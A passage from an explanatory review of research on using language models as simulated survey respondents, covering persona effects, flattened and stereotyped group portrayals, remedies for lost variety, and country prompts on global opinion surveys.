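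### What happens after a change of model or wording

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a pollster who has checked how a persona attribute affects one model's answers can rely on that result when she changes the prompt or the model. It covers 57 attributes, from demographics and values to work and daily habits, and seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair made up of a base model and its post-trained version.

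To measure an attribute's effect, they asked the same two-answer question twice and changed only that attribute:

effect = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p′ / (1 − p′))

Here p and p′ are the probabilities of the first answer under the two personas. If a persona who likes risk picks it 80 percent of the time and a cautious one 50 percent of the time, the effect is 1.39. Zhou and colleagues then looked for a rule to predict the post-trained model's effects from the base model's. Their baseline multiplies every effect by the same number. If that number is 2, the effect of 1.39 becomes 2.77. With the cautious persona still at 50 percent, the persona who likes risk would then pick the first answer 94 percent of the time.

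The richer rule gives each attribute its own multiplier for each type of question. The researchers fitted both rules on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. In OLMo-3, where the evidence was strongest, the richer rule reduced the typical prediction error from 1.05 to 1.01. The improvement is small, but it shows that post-training does more than make a model react more strongly to personas in general. In OLMo-3, post-training strengthened most effects but weakened those of gender.

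Multipliers learned from one pair of models were of little use for another. Even when rescaled for the new pair, they predicted worse than the single multiplier in 40 of 42 transfers, significantly so in 29. When the researchers reworded the prompt, relearning the multipliers worked better than reusing the old ones in all six pairs tested. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt had a smaller effect, and the old multipliers often remained useful.

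Hu and Collier had found that changing the order and phrasing of the persona variables made little difference. The two results are compatible because Hu and Collier compared overall scores, which can stay the same while one attribute's effect grows and another's shrinks. A researcher who wants to compare old and young respondents needs the separate effects to be accurate.

In a separate comparison with human surveys, Zhou and colleagues found that choosing the version of a model that responded more strongly to personas could make its answers less like people's. Adjusting the temperature removed most of this disadvantage, but the models still put some groups in the wrong order.

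Most of these tests require a base model, which companies do not offer for their leading closed models. Zhou and colleagues also compared prompts using only the post-trained models, and rewording again favoured relearning in all six. A user could repeat that test on a closed model that returns log-probabilities. Without such a test, it is safer to assume that a check of one prompt on one version of a closed model applies only to that prompt and version.

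### Representing an identity and using it

When naming a group barely changes a model's answers, the model may know nothing about the group, or it may have the information and not use it. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tried to separate the two in Mistral-7B, an open base model. The study covered 169 groups defined by two attributes each, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, and had three steps:

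1. Use 15 Pew polls to measure how far apart each pair of groups is in its real answers.
2. Give the model a description of each group, record the numbers it computes at 1,089 places inside the network, and measure how far apart the same pairs are at each place.
3. Correlate the two sets of distances.

Groups with similar opinions tended to have similar representations. The correlation reached 0.63 at the best of the many places tested, after correcting for that selection. The match was good for combinations of age and party or education and income, but weak for race and religion.

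The model made very little use of this when it answered. Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt and measured how much closer the prediction came to the new group:

shift = WD(p̂_A, p_B) − WD(p̂_B, p_B)

Here p̂_A and p̂_B are the model's predictions for groups A and B, and p_B is B's real distribution. The average shift was about 0.004, while the total error was about 0.37. On one question, the real answers of two age groups differed by 11 percentage points, but the full swap moved the model's answer by 1.7 points.

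Robbani also ran a placebo comparison, which the first OpinionQA test lacked. On the whole, the prediction for one group was no closer to that group's real answers than to another group's, so the label had almost no group-specific effect in this model.

A simple regression on the internal values of one small component of the network predicted the groups' answers 21 to 31 percent more accurately than the model's own replies did. Ignoring the target group and averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question was more accurate still. For groups defined by age and party, this average had an error of 0.133, compared with 0.300 for the model's replies.

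Users cannot read or change a closed model's internal numbers, because that requires its weights, but they can repeat the swap, which requires only prompts and a way to read the answers. In the post-trained version of Mistral-7B, the swap moved the predictions by 3.9 percent of their error, which is still very little. Larger closed models are probably more sensitive to the named group, since naming it cut the error in GPT-4's written percentages on OpinionQA by more than half.

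### Closed models that follow the profile too closely

More recent closed models seem to have the opposite fault. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions from each person's profile, which included country and personal values. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in answers the profile explained for the human respondents and for each model, in units of the variance of the human answers.

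| Source of the answers | Variation that the profile explains | Correlation with the real person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.192 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.26 |

The profile explained 19 percent of the variance in people's answers, so even a model that gave the average answer for every profile would have a correlation of only √0.192, or 0.44, with individuals' answers. Both closed models reached roughly 60 percent of that correlation. They also exaggerated the differences between profiles. Measured by standard deviation, the spread between profiles was about 1.8 times its real size in Gemini's answers and 1.6 times in GPT-5-mini's.

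Suchecki and Florès found that the closed models' answers depended most on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70 percent in GPT-5-mini's, compared with about a third in people's. This does not contradict Robbani's result for Mistral-7B, because the two studies used different models, profiles and ways of reading answers. A statement of someone's values also bears more directly on an attitude question than age or religion does.

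Leaving out the dominant attributes only partly solves the problem. When the researchers withheld the three strongest attributes, the profile explained about half as much of the variation, and the models relied more on a few of the remaining ones. When they withheld only the strongest, the second strongest took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. A user who tests attributes by removing them one at a time may therefore see little change and wrongly conclude that the model had not relied on the removed attribute.

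## Lost variety within groups and stereotyped answers

Even when a prompt brings a group's average closer to the survey's, the simulated members may be too similar to one another, which researchers call flattening. Their answers may also reflect what other people think of the group more than what its members say. ChatGPT's feeling thermometer ratings varied too little, and Pew Research Center's 2026 test produced some nearly unanimous groups. Free-text answers show more clearly what such groups are missing.

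### Members and outsiders

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared four models with 3,200 human participants. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. The study covered 16 American identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age or disability. For each identity, some participants from the group answered as themselves, while others from outside it answered as they imagined a member would.

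One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two others asked for political views on subjects that divide people by race, gender or whichever attribute defined the group. Wang and colleagues used an embedding model to find the member's answer and the outsider's answer closest in meaning to each language model answer, then checked which of the two was closer. They also used five other measures of similarity. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for the first question and 48 for the two political ones. The table shows how many comparisons found the models' answers significantly closer to those of outsiders.

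| Persona | Life in America (of 24) | Political views (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Member of Generation Z | – | 27 |
| Woman | – | 26 |

For each of these identities, more than half the comparisons on at least one kind of question found the models closer to outsiders than to members. Some of the majorities are slim, and the six measures are not independent because they are based on the same answers. On tasks such as judging whether a message is toxic, the models were no closer to outsiders than to members.

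Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is that training text seldom records who wrote it. A phrase such as "a white person" often comes from somebody who is not white, because white Americans rarely mention their own race. Other people also often write about people with impaired vision. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to see images of crowds at the border, which is a sighted person's idea of what would matter.

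In a 2026 interview with Mother Jones, Wang compared the models' portrayals to a film about Black people with only white writers and actors. The comparison explains the idea well, but her study's results for Black personas are not among its clearest. The method is also limited because members' and outsiders' answers did not differ significantly for many identities. In those cases, it means little if a model's answers are slightly closer to one set than the other.

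To remedy this, the team replaced the label with a name, such as "Darnell Pierre" for a Black man. This often moved the answers for Black men and women closer to those of actual group members, though not all the way, and it failed for Black men on Llama-2. It helped less with white personas. A name also cannot indicate that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision, two of the identities for which a remedy was most needed.

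### Measuring flattening

To measure variety, Wang and colleagues collected 100 answers to each question from each model and each group of people. One of their measures is the average distance in meaning between two answers:

variety = average of (1 − sim(u, v)) over all pairs of answers

Here u and v are the lists of numbers that represent two answers, and sim is their cosine similarity. Variety is 0 if all 100 answers mean the same thing. The other measures were the total variance of these numbers, the share of words and word pairs that few other answers contained, and how many of five opinion categories appeared at least once.

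All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo typically covered only three of the five categories. That count is less certain than the other measures because participants classified their own answers, while GPT-3.5 classified the models' answers.

The models' answers about being non-binary repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, and lacked the variety of the participants' answers. One participant used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary.

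Model-written answers can each cover more themes than human answers while varying less from one another. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compares human and model-written answers to a question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical model-written answer covered four themes, while the typical human answer covered one. But the model-written answers were more alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.535, against 0.347 for the human answers. The comparison comes from research on survey takers who use language models and did not test personas.

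### Views that are unusual for the group

Flattening matters most for people who disagree with their own group, and many people do. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) reports that 44.5 percent of American liberals and conservatives in Pew's data held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

They then tested whether models could speak for such people. Each persona combined a group with a view, for example a liberal who supports higher military spending. They call a persona incongruous if members of the group are less likely than others to hold the view. The test used 60 views about politics, race and gender. Seven models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote 50 statements for each persona, and GPT-4 judged which side of the issue each statement supported. Its judgments closely matched those of human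 raters.

The steerability score is the percentage of statements on the side that the prompt specified:

| Model and subject | View only | View common in the group | View uncommon in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-model average, politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Seven-model average, race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Seven-model average, gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, politics | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.5 |
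| GPT-3.5 Turbo, race | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, gender | 98.2 | 98.0 | 98.6 |

Averaged over the three subjects, incongruous personas scored 9.7 points lower than the others. Stating the view in the prompt should have made the task easy. When the prompt gave only the view, GPT-3.5 Turbo never argued the wrong side of a political issue, but when the prompt added a political label that did not fit the view, about one in six statements took the side typical of the label. An ordinary survey simulation does not state the view, so nothing in the prompt would counteract the stereotype.

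A model can also score high on steerability without representing a group's range of arguments. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest steerability but the least varied statements. The average distance in meaning between its statements was 0.186, compared with 0.353 to 0.535 for the other six models.

Liu, Diab and Fried also checked whether multiple-choice answers predict what models write. They gave each model the original Pew questions and recorded which view it chose. In the writing task, the models were easier to steer toward that view only 51.5 percent of the time, which is about chance. The probability that a model gave to a view in multiple choice explained 1.8 percent of the variation in steerability. The multiple-choice questions named no group, so this does not directly compare the same persona in both formats. But it does mean that a pollster cannot use a model's default survey answers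 to predict which views it can argue for.

### The same totals from different people

Multiple-choice answers can be stereotyped too, even when the totals for every question are right. The model in the earlier example about guns and taxes missed a link between two opinions, whereas a stereotyped model exaggerates such links. Here are two invented samples of 100 people who answered one question about climate rules and another about spending on veterans' health care:

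| Supports | Real sample | Simulated sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 38 | 55 |
| Climate rules only | 22 | 5 |
| Veterans' care only | 22 | 5 |
| Neither | 18 | 35 |
| **Total for climate rules** | **60** | **60** |
| **Total for veterans' care** | **60** | **60** |

For two yes-or-no questions the correlation is

r = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who support each policy and p₁₂ is the share who support both. It is 0.08 in the real sample and 0.79 in the simulated one. A campaign looking for people who want climate rules but no extra money for veterans would expect to find 5 in 100 instead of 22.

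In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues examined both variety and correlations. They had Phi-3 Mini, a small open model, answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey for ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT, which consists of versions of the same model fine-tuned on Reddit forums where members of each group answer questions. Each version answered every question 500 times.

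OpinionGPT's answer distributions were closer to the survey for most groups. Persona prompts made the model's answers less varied than they were with no persona, and much less varied than people's. With these prompts, all of a group's valid answers were identical on 6 to 17 questions, depending on the group. OpinionGPT often exaggerated the disagreement within a group, but every method gave liberals and conservatives too little variety.

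To compare correlations, Williams and colleagues calculated each group's average answer to every question. For each pair of questions, they measured whether groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other. The table gives the correlation between the resulting pattern and the human pattern, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Source of the answers | Between questions | Between broad topics |
|---|---|---|
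| Persona prompts | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Human averages shuffled among groups | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Persona prompts did better here, although OpinionGPT had matched human answers better on questions taken separately. Neither came close to the human pattern. Williams and colleagues suggest that persona prompts have an advantage because one model answers for all ten groups, while separate fine-tuning may let the versions diverge. Their method compares groups, so it cannot detect the error in the climate and veterans example, which concerns individuals.

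*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, by Bang, Kim and Min, does compare individuals, and it includes a current closed model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The prompts gave the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey participants. One of the three surveys had 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. These are the results for that survey, where 1 means the same as among people:

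| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Variance that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

Political scientists have long found that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged hold consistent ideologies. In the simulated public, however, almost everyone held a consistent ideology. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme on every measure, so newer and larger models have not obviously solved the problem. The procedure may explain part of its result, because the model answered all of a persona's questions in one request and could make each answer fit the others.

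### Where the variety goes

Wang and colleagues trace flattening to the way developers train models to predict text, which they say rewards likely answers at the expense of a wide range. This argument has a weakness. On a question with several answers, the average training penalty is

loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of writers who give answer i and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. The penalty is lowest when the two match. If writers split 40/30/20/10, a model with the same split has a loss of 1.28, while one that puts 97 percent on the first answer and 1 percent on each of the others has a loss of 2.78. Pre-training therefore discourages flattening. It can still leave a model unable to tell whose opinion it has learned, which would explain the outsider portrayals better than it explains the lack of variety.

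Post-training is a more likely cause of the lack of variety. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared pairs of models and found that post-training makes simulated individuals less accurate. Liu, Diab and Fried tested two models, each with and without extra training on replies that raters preferred. This training made both models easier to steer but reduced the distance between their statements, from 0.535 to 0.478 in the larger model and from 0.522 to 0.431 in the smaller. Wang and colleagues tested only post-trained models. The developers of Wizard Vicuna Uncensored removed moralizing replies from its training data but still trained it as an assistant, so its flat answers do not rule out post-training as the cause.

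Answers from GPT-3, which had no post-training, varied about as much as people's in one comparison. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) divided the standard deviation of models' answers by that of people's in four datasets. The typical ratio was 0.99 for the GPT-3 answers that Argyle and colleagues had collected from mock interviews, and between 0.49 and 0.63 for newer models in the other three datasets. The comparison is imperfect because only four of the GPT-3 questions qualified, and the prompts for them included the person's other answers. The ratio of 0.63 also comes from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes a model pick its most likely answer.

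Group labels can change a model's answers even when its training and temperature stay the same. GPT-3.5 Turbo began to argue the wrong side of political issues when only the label changed. Phi-3 also gave less varied answers with persona prompts than without them. In both cases, the label seems to have led the model to answer as a typical member of the group.

Picking the most likely answer also removes variety, but it cannot fully explain the loss. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests at a temperature of 1, where a model samples answers according to its own probabilities, and the answers were still too similar.

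### Restoring variety

Raising the temperature further, the simplest remedy, did little to make GPT-4's answers more varied. At a temperature of 1.4, its answers became nonsensical. They contained as many unusual words as people's answers, but were still less varied on every other measure.

Phi-3's persona answers also varied little. With answers scored from 0 to 1, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased their variance from 0.068 to 0.078 and produced more invalid answers. Some of that variance came from the order of the options rather than from opinion. Reversing the order moved Phi-3's average answer by about 0.20, and Williams and colleagues reversed it in half the runs to cancel the bias. Mixing two equally sized sets of answers whose averages differ by 0.20 adds 0.20²/4, or 0.01, to the variance.

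More varied answers are an improvement only if they vary in the way people's do. Suppose half of a group always supports a policy and half always opposes it. A model that flips a coin for every simulated member also gets a 50/50 split. Asked again, the real members all repeat their answers, but half of the simulated ones switch sides. The usual measure of this is reliability:

R = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within each person)

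It is 1 for the real group and 0 for the coin flips.

Random answers also make correlations look more human. If two questions have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

Suppose a correlation is 0.30 among humans and 0.60 among a model's personas. Adding enough noise to reduce both reliabilities from 1 to 0.5 lowers the model's correlation to 0.30. This matches the human figure, but the personas' answers before the noise is added still follow the party line.

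Bang and colleagues found this with Qwen. They first adjusted the answers to match each party's real totals, then tried each of the common remedies with the settings that worked best on other respondents. In the table, 1 is the human level.

| Prompt or remedy | Correlation between unrelated issues | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, party and ideology | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| Higher temperature | 0.86 | 0.34 |
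| Instruction to hold mixed views, best of five wordings | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| First-person backstory | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Life story written by a model | 1.02 | 0.43 |

The correlations came close to human levels, but the simulated respondents became even less consistent. In a survey that asked everyone the same questions twice, ten days apart, real respondents moved to the other side of the scale 8.1 percent of the time. Under the four remedies the team tested, Qwen's simulated respondents did so 14.9 to 18.1 percent of the time, so a researcher using them would report a shift in opinion that never happened. On Gemma, whose answers were much less random, the correlations under the same remedies were still 1.68 to 1.95 times the human level.

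Their own solution gives each persona lasting differences from its party. The prompt describes how closely the person follows politics, which values matter to them, and the issues on which they are more liberal or conservative than people who share their politics. The program draws these traits at random instead of copying them from real people. With Qwen, this brought reliability to 0.95 and the correlation between unrelated issues to 1.10. Adding hobbies and routines instead worked less well, so the gain did not come from longer prompts alone.

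A user of a closed model can add the same traits, but the full method also sharpens the answers with log-probabilities, which GPT-6.1 Sol did not provide. Adding the traits to that model had mixed results. When Bang and colleagues adjusted the answers only to national totals, the traits reduced the error in the correlations from 3.91 to 2.47. When they adjusted to each party's totals, the traits increased the error from 1.91 to 2.22.

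*Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that the main problems with social simulation are tractable, and it recommends prompts with more context and fine-tuning on social science data. Park and colleagues' results support adding context, since their agents gave more varied answers when given interviews and survey responses. But those details came from the people the agents were imitating.

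Details that a model invents can make the results worse. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with census-based personas that listed age, sex, race and state, then had open models add income and occupation, political views and finally a free-form biography. The more a model wrote, the further left the simulated votes moved. With the fullest biographies, the Democrats won every state in Llama 3.1 70B's simulation of the 2024 election. The longer descriptions were also more positive in tone, so they brought the model's own tendencies into the sample.

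Even real details about people recover only a little of how their answers differ. Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer to each question, then measured how much of the remaining variation between people was explained by GPT-4.1's answers. The share was 0.1 percent with an empty persona, 2.2 percent with demographics and 4.4 percent with a full record of the person's earlier surveys. In a related survey that asked people the same questions twice, about 61 percent of this variation was stable, so most of what the model missed was probably not random noise.

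Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of its answers from 63 to 93 percent of the human level. But its answers then explained 1.7 percent of the variation in how particular people differed on particular questions, down from 4.3 percent. Much of the added variety therefore did not match how those people actually differed.

Models can also easily give varied answers without any knowledge of a group. Wang and colleagues gave models short random biographies, personality types or star signs instead of demographic identities, and for every model at least one of these produced as wide a range of answers as any demographic attribute did. They recommend such prompts to people who want many different ideas, such as possible harms from a new app. Pollsters need a stricter test, and Bang and colleagues recommend reporting reliability. On a closed model, that means running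 every simulated respondent at least twice and comparing the changes in their answers with those in a survey that questioned the same people twice.

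## Country prompts on global surveys

Most of the prompts described so far named groups of Americans, but a prompt can just as easily name a country. The survey results used for comparison are often less noisy for a country than for an American subgroup, because the World Values Survey requires at least 1,200 respondents per country, while a subgroup may have a few dozen. However, outsiders wrote much of the English text about people in other countries, so stereotypes are a risk here too.

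### GlobalOpinionQA

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset for comparing models' answers with those of people in many countries. Its 2,556 multiple-choice questions come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys (2,203) and the World Values Survey (353). The team tested one closed model, made by their employer, Anthropic. The model was trained mostly on English text, and North Americans provided most of the human feedback for its post-training.

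They asked the questions under three conditions:

| Condition | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Default | The survey question in English |
| Country | "How would someone from Turkey answer the following question", then the same question |
| Language | The question in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, with no country named |

They read the model's probabilities for the answer letters and compared them with each country's answers. Their measure is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance:

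similarity = 1 − √(½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m))

Here p is the country's distribution, q is the model's, m is the average of the two, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the similarity runs from 0 to 1. For the example group whose answers split 40/30/20/10, a uniform guess scores 0.80 and a model that puts all its probability on the first answer scores 0.37. Like total variation, the measure does not depend on the order of the answers.

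### Closer to the named country

By default, the model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model also put too much probability on a single answer. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of American, 49 percent of Turkish and 83 percent of Russian respondents chose the economy.

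When the prompt named a country, such as Russia or China, the model's answers became most similar to that country's. This is better evidence that a model uses the label than Santurkar and colleagues' finding of similar gains across groups, because the other countries serve as a rough placebo test. But the answers may still differ greatly from those of the named country, and Durmus and colleagues do not report the average gain.

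One of their examples shows how large the remaining error can be. The question is whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable.

| Source | "Morally unacceptable" |
|---|---|
| American respondents | about 31% |
| Russian respondents | about 31% |
| Model, no country named | 0.8% |
| Model, asked about Russia | 73.9% |

With the country prompt, the model went from an underestimate of 30 points to an overestimate of 43. It also gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5 percent, though 42 percent of Russians chose that answer. Its written answer cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned superficial associations between countries and values.

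The wording may be part of the problem, since "someone from Russia" refers to one person and encourages the model to pick the most likely answer. That cannot be the whole explanation, because "morally acceptable" was the most likely answer. Similarly, the model mostly agreed by default that people are better off in a free market, but mostly disagreed when asked about Turkey, where most respondents agree. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often a country prompt makes an answer worse.

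### Asking in another language

Changing the language did not have the same effect. The model's answers in Russian were still closer to those of the United States, Canada and some European countries than to Russia's. One question was whether the government should be able to prevent statements calling for violent protests. The model answered yes when asked in English about Turkey, as did 57 percent of Turkish respondents, but when it was asked in Turkish, its answer favored people's right to make such statements.

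The model did the translation itself, but native speakers rated samples of it between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5 on average, so poor translation is an unlikely cause.

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested seven later models and found that prompting in a country's own language did move answers toward those of its people. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) found in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* that the effect was modest compared with the advantage Western countries started with. Later models have probably learned from more text in other languages than earlier ones, which could explain the difference from earlier results. A pollster who wants Turkish opinion should still name Turkey in the prompt and test whether prompting in Turkish helps.

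### Newer closed models

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested country prompts on later OpenAI models, using the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six scores for national culture, such as individualism. The table shows each model's total distance from the countries' real scores.

| Model | No country named | Country named | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 710 | 668 | 5.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,015 | 978 | 3.6% |
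| GPT-5 | 1,174 | 1,006 | 14.3% |

The paper reports slightly larger improvements because it divides by the distance that remains after prompting. Naming the country in the prompt helped GPT-5 the most, but its answers were still further from the real scores than GPT-4's were when no country was named.

When no country was named, GPT-5 answered much as it did when prompted to answer as an American. Its answers differed from its American ones by a total of 28 points across the six scores, and from its Japanese ones by 359. GPT-5 also produced very large differences between countries. On individualism, which normally runs from 0 to 100, GPT-4 scored 59 as an American and 44 as a Japanese person, while GPT-5 scored 88 and −4. These scores are national averages, so they don't show whether the model reproduced disagreement within a country.

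### Building a country from simulated groups

Instead of asking about a country as a whole, a user can simulate the groups that live in it and add them up. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, do this without any survey answers. The procedure has three stages:

1. **Groups.** A model picks the attributes that matter for the question from education, religion and ethnicity. Age and gender are always included. A program lists every combination and estimates its share of the population by multiplying the published shares of each attribute, as if they were independent. It drops impossible combinations, and the model drops implausible ones.
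2. **Perspectives.** For each group, the model writes a typical persona and then several different opinions that such a person might hold.
3. **Distribution.** The model answers the survey question once from each perspective. The program averages the resulting probabilities within each group and then across the groups.

The last stage comes to

P(o) = Σᵢ wᵢ × (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ(o)

where o is an answer, wᵢ is the weight of group i, mᵢ is its number of perspectives, and Pᵢⱼ(o) is the probability of the answer from perspective j.

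For a question about whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, the method divided Belgium's population into 29 groups. One group was Christian men aged 15 to 64 with higher education. Their persona, Pieter, got two perspectives, that Germany has too much influence and that it has about the right amount. A typical question needed 16 groups and 44 perspectives.

Wu and colleagues tested four open models on 28,763 pairs of a country and a question from GlobalOpinionQA. They used three baselines. Direct prompting named only the country. Chain of thought had the model consider several viewpoints before it answered. Modular Pluralism, an earlier method, averages the answers of models that its developers fine-tuned on texts from different communities. These are the average Jensen–Shannon distances, where lower is better:

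| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.322 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.408 |
| Chain of thought | 0.391 | 0.481 | 0.389 | 0.423 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
| Demographic Pluralism, population weights | 0.288 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.284 |
| Demographic Pluralism, equal weights | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |

With equal weights, the method reduced the error of direct prompting by 11 percent on Mistral-7B and by 31 to 36 percent on the others. Chain-of-thought prompting was worse than direct prompting on three models and about equal on the fourth.

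Giving every group the same weight worked slightly better than weighting each group by its share of the population. In the Belgian example, equal weights count the largest group, about 12 percent of the population, the same as the smallest, about 0.02 percent. The result is surprising because population weights should work better if the estimates for the groups are accurate. Wu and colleagues found that the estimates tended to be worse for larger groups, which helps explain the result but is not a reason to use equal weights in general.

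Much of the gain seems to come from averaging many opinions. When each group had one perspective instead of several, Qwen2.5-7B's error rose from 0.211 to 0.314 on the questions with individual survey records. On GlobalOpinionQA, this change did more harm than removing the demographics from the prompts. Errors were larger for separate groups than for whole countries (0.267 against 0.211), so some group errors cancelled out in the national totals.

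The way Wu and colleagues estimated the probabilities may have favoured averaging. They used a temperature of 0.1, which would turn a correct 40/30/20/10 split into roughly 95/5/0/0. Direct prompting would then appear to put nearly all the probability on one answer even if the model's original probabilities were correct, and averaging dozens of perspectives would restore variety that the low temperature had removed. None of the baselines had the model write out percentages, the method that had worked best for post-trained models.

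The method did not simply spread its probability evenly across the answers. Where more than 60 percent of a country gave the same answer, its predictions stayed about as concentrated as those of the other methods. On a closed model without log-probabilities, a user could ask for percentages from each perspective. Five perspectives kept much of the benefit in most tests, which would limit the number of queries, but nobody has shown that the method still helps when the model states percentages instead.

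### Sixty-three personas and one question

Czolgowski and Iyasele also combined countries with demographics, but scored every group separately. Their 63 personas specified a country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. They asked three open models, from the United States, Poland and China, one World Values Survey question 100 times per persona: "How important is God in your life?", on a scale from 1 to 10. They used Slovakia as a substitute for Poland, which the survey wave did not cover. The table gives Wasserstein distances, normalized for the length of the scale.

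| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma3-12B (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model did best on its home country, and Qwen did worst on China. Most of Qwen's answers were around 7 or 8, even for Chinese personas, while 52 percent of Chinese respondents chose 1.

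The low scores for China are weak evidence that the models can reproduce Chinese opinion. The Chinese average is 2.8, so a model that always answered 1 would have a distance of (2.8 − 1)/9 = 0.20, about the same as Gemma's. Gemma's score also conflicts with the paper's description of its answers as almost always 7, whatever the country. Always answering 7 would put it at least (7 − 2.8)/9 = 0.47 from the Chinese average, so either the description or the score must be wrong.

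The study did not include a test without a persona, so it cannot show how much the prompts helped. Some groups had as few as ten real respondents, which makes their scores very uncertain. Fine-tuning Bielik on the five American personas it matched worst improved its answers for them but increased its average error for Chinese personas by half.

### Country labels and domestic labels

A country label can carry a great deal of information or almost none, depending on the question and the countries. For the question about God, the survey's averages and standard deviations are enough to calculate how much of the variance the label explains in a sample drawn equally from two countries:

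| Countries | Average answers | Variance explained by country |
|---|---|---|
| China and the United States | 2.8 and 6.7 | 30% |
| Slovakia and the United States | 6.4 and 6.7 | 0.2% |

Czolgowski and Iyasele chose this question because countries differ so much on it. A typical question would give far less than 30 percent. For Slovaks and Americans, the label is about as uninformative as party was in the library hours example.

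Models do not seem to use country labels more effectively than labels for American groups. In the readout benchmark by Meister and colleagues, GPT-4's written percentages had 48 percent as much error as a uniform guess when the prompt named an American group, and 66 percent as much when it named a country. Three of the other four models showed the same pattern, and Opus showed the reverse. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it is consistent with the finding that examples of real answers helped more for countries than for American groups.

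### The countries served worst

According to Czolgowski and Iyasele's summary, the seven models that Liu and colleagues tested matched the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best. They did worst on Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh, whose main languages do not use the Latin alphabet and which contribute little to English training text. Naming the country in the prompt does not always help. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that it improved the match for 71 to 81 percent of countries when Tao and colleagues (2024) tested later GPT models.

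National wealth does not reliably predict where a model will fail. When Wu and colleagues grouped countries by income and development, the baselines' errors usually differed between groups but were not consistently higher for poorer countries. Their method had the lowest error in every group.

### Old surveys and published totals

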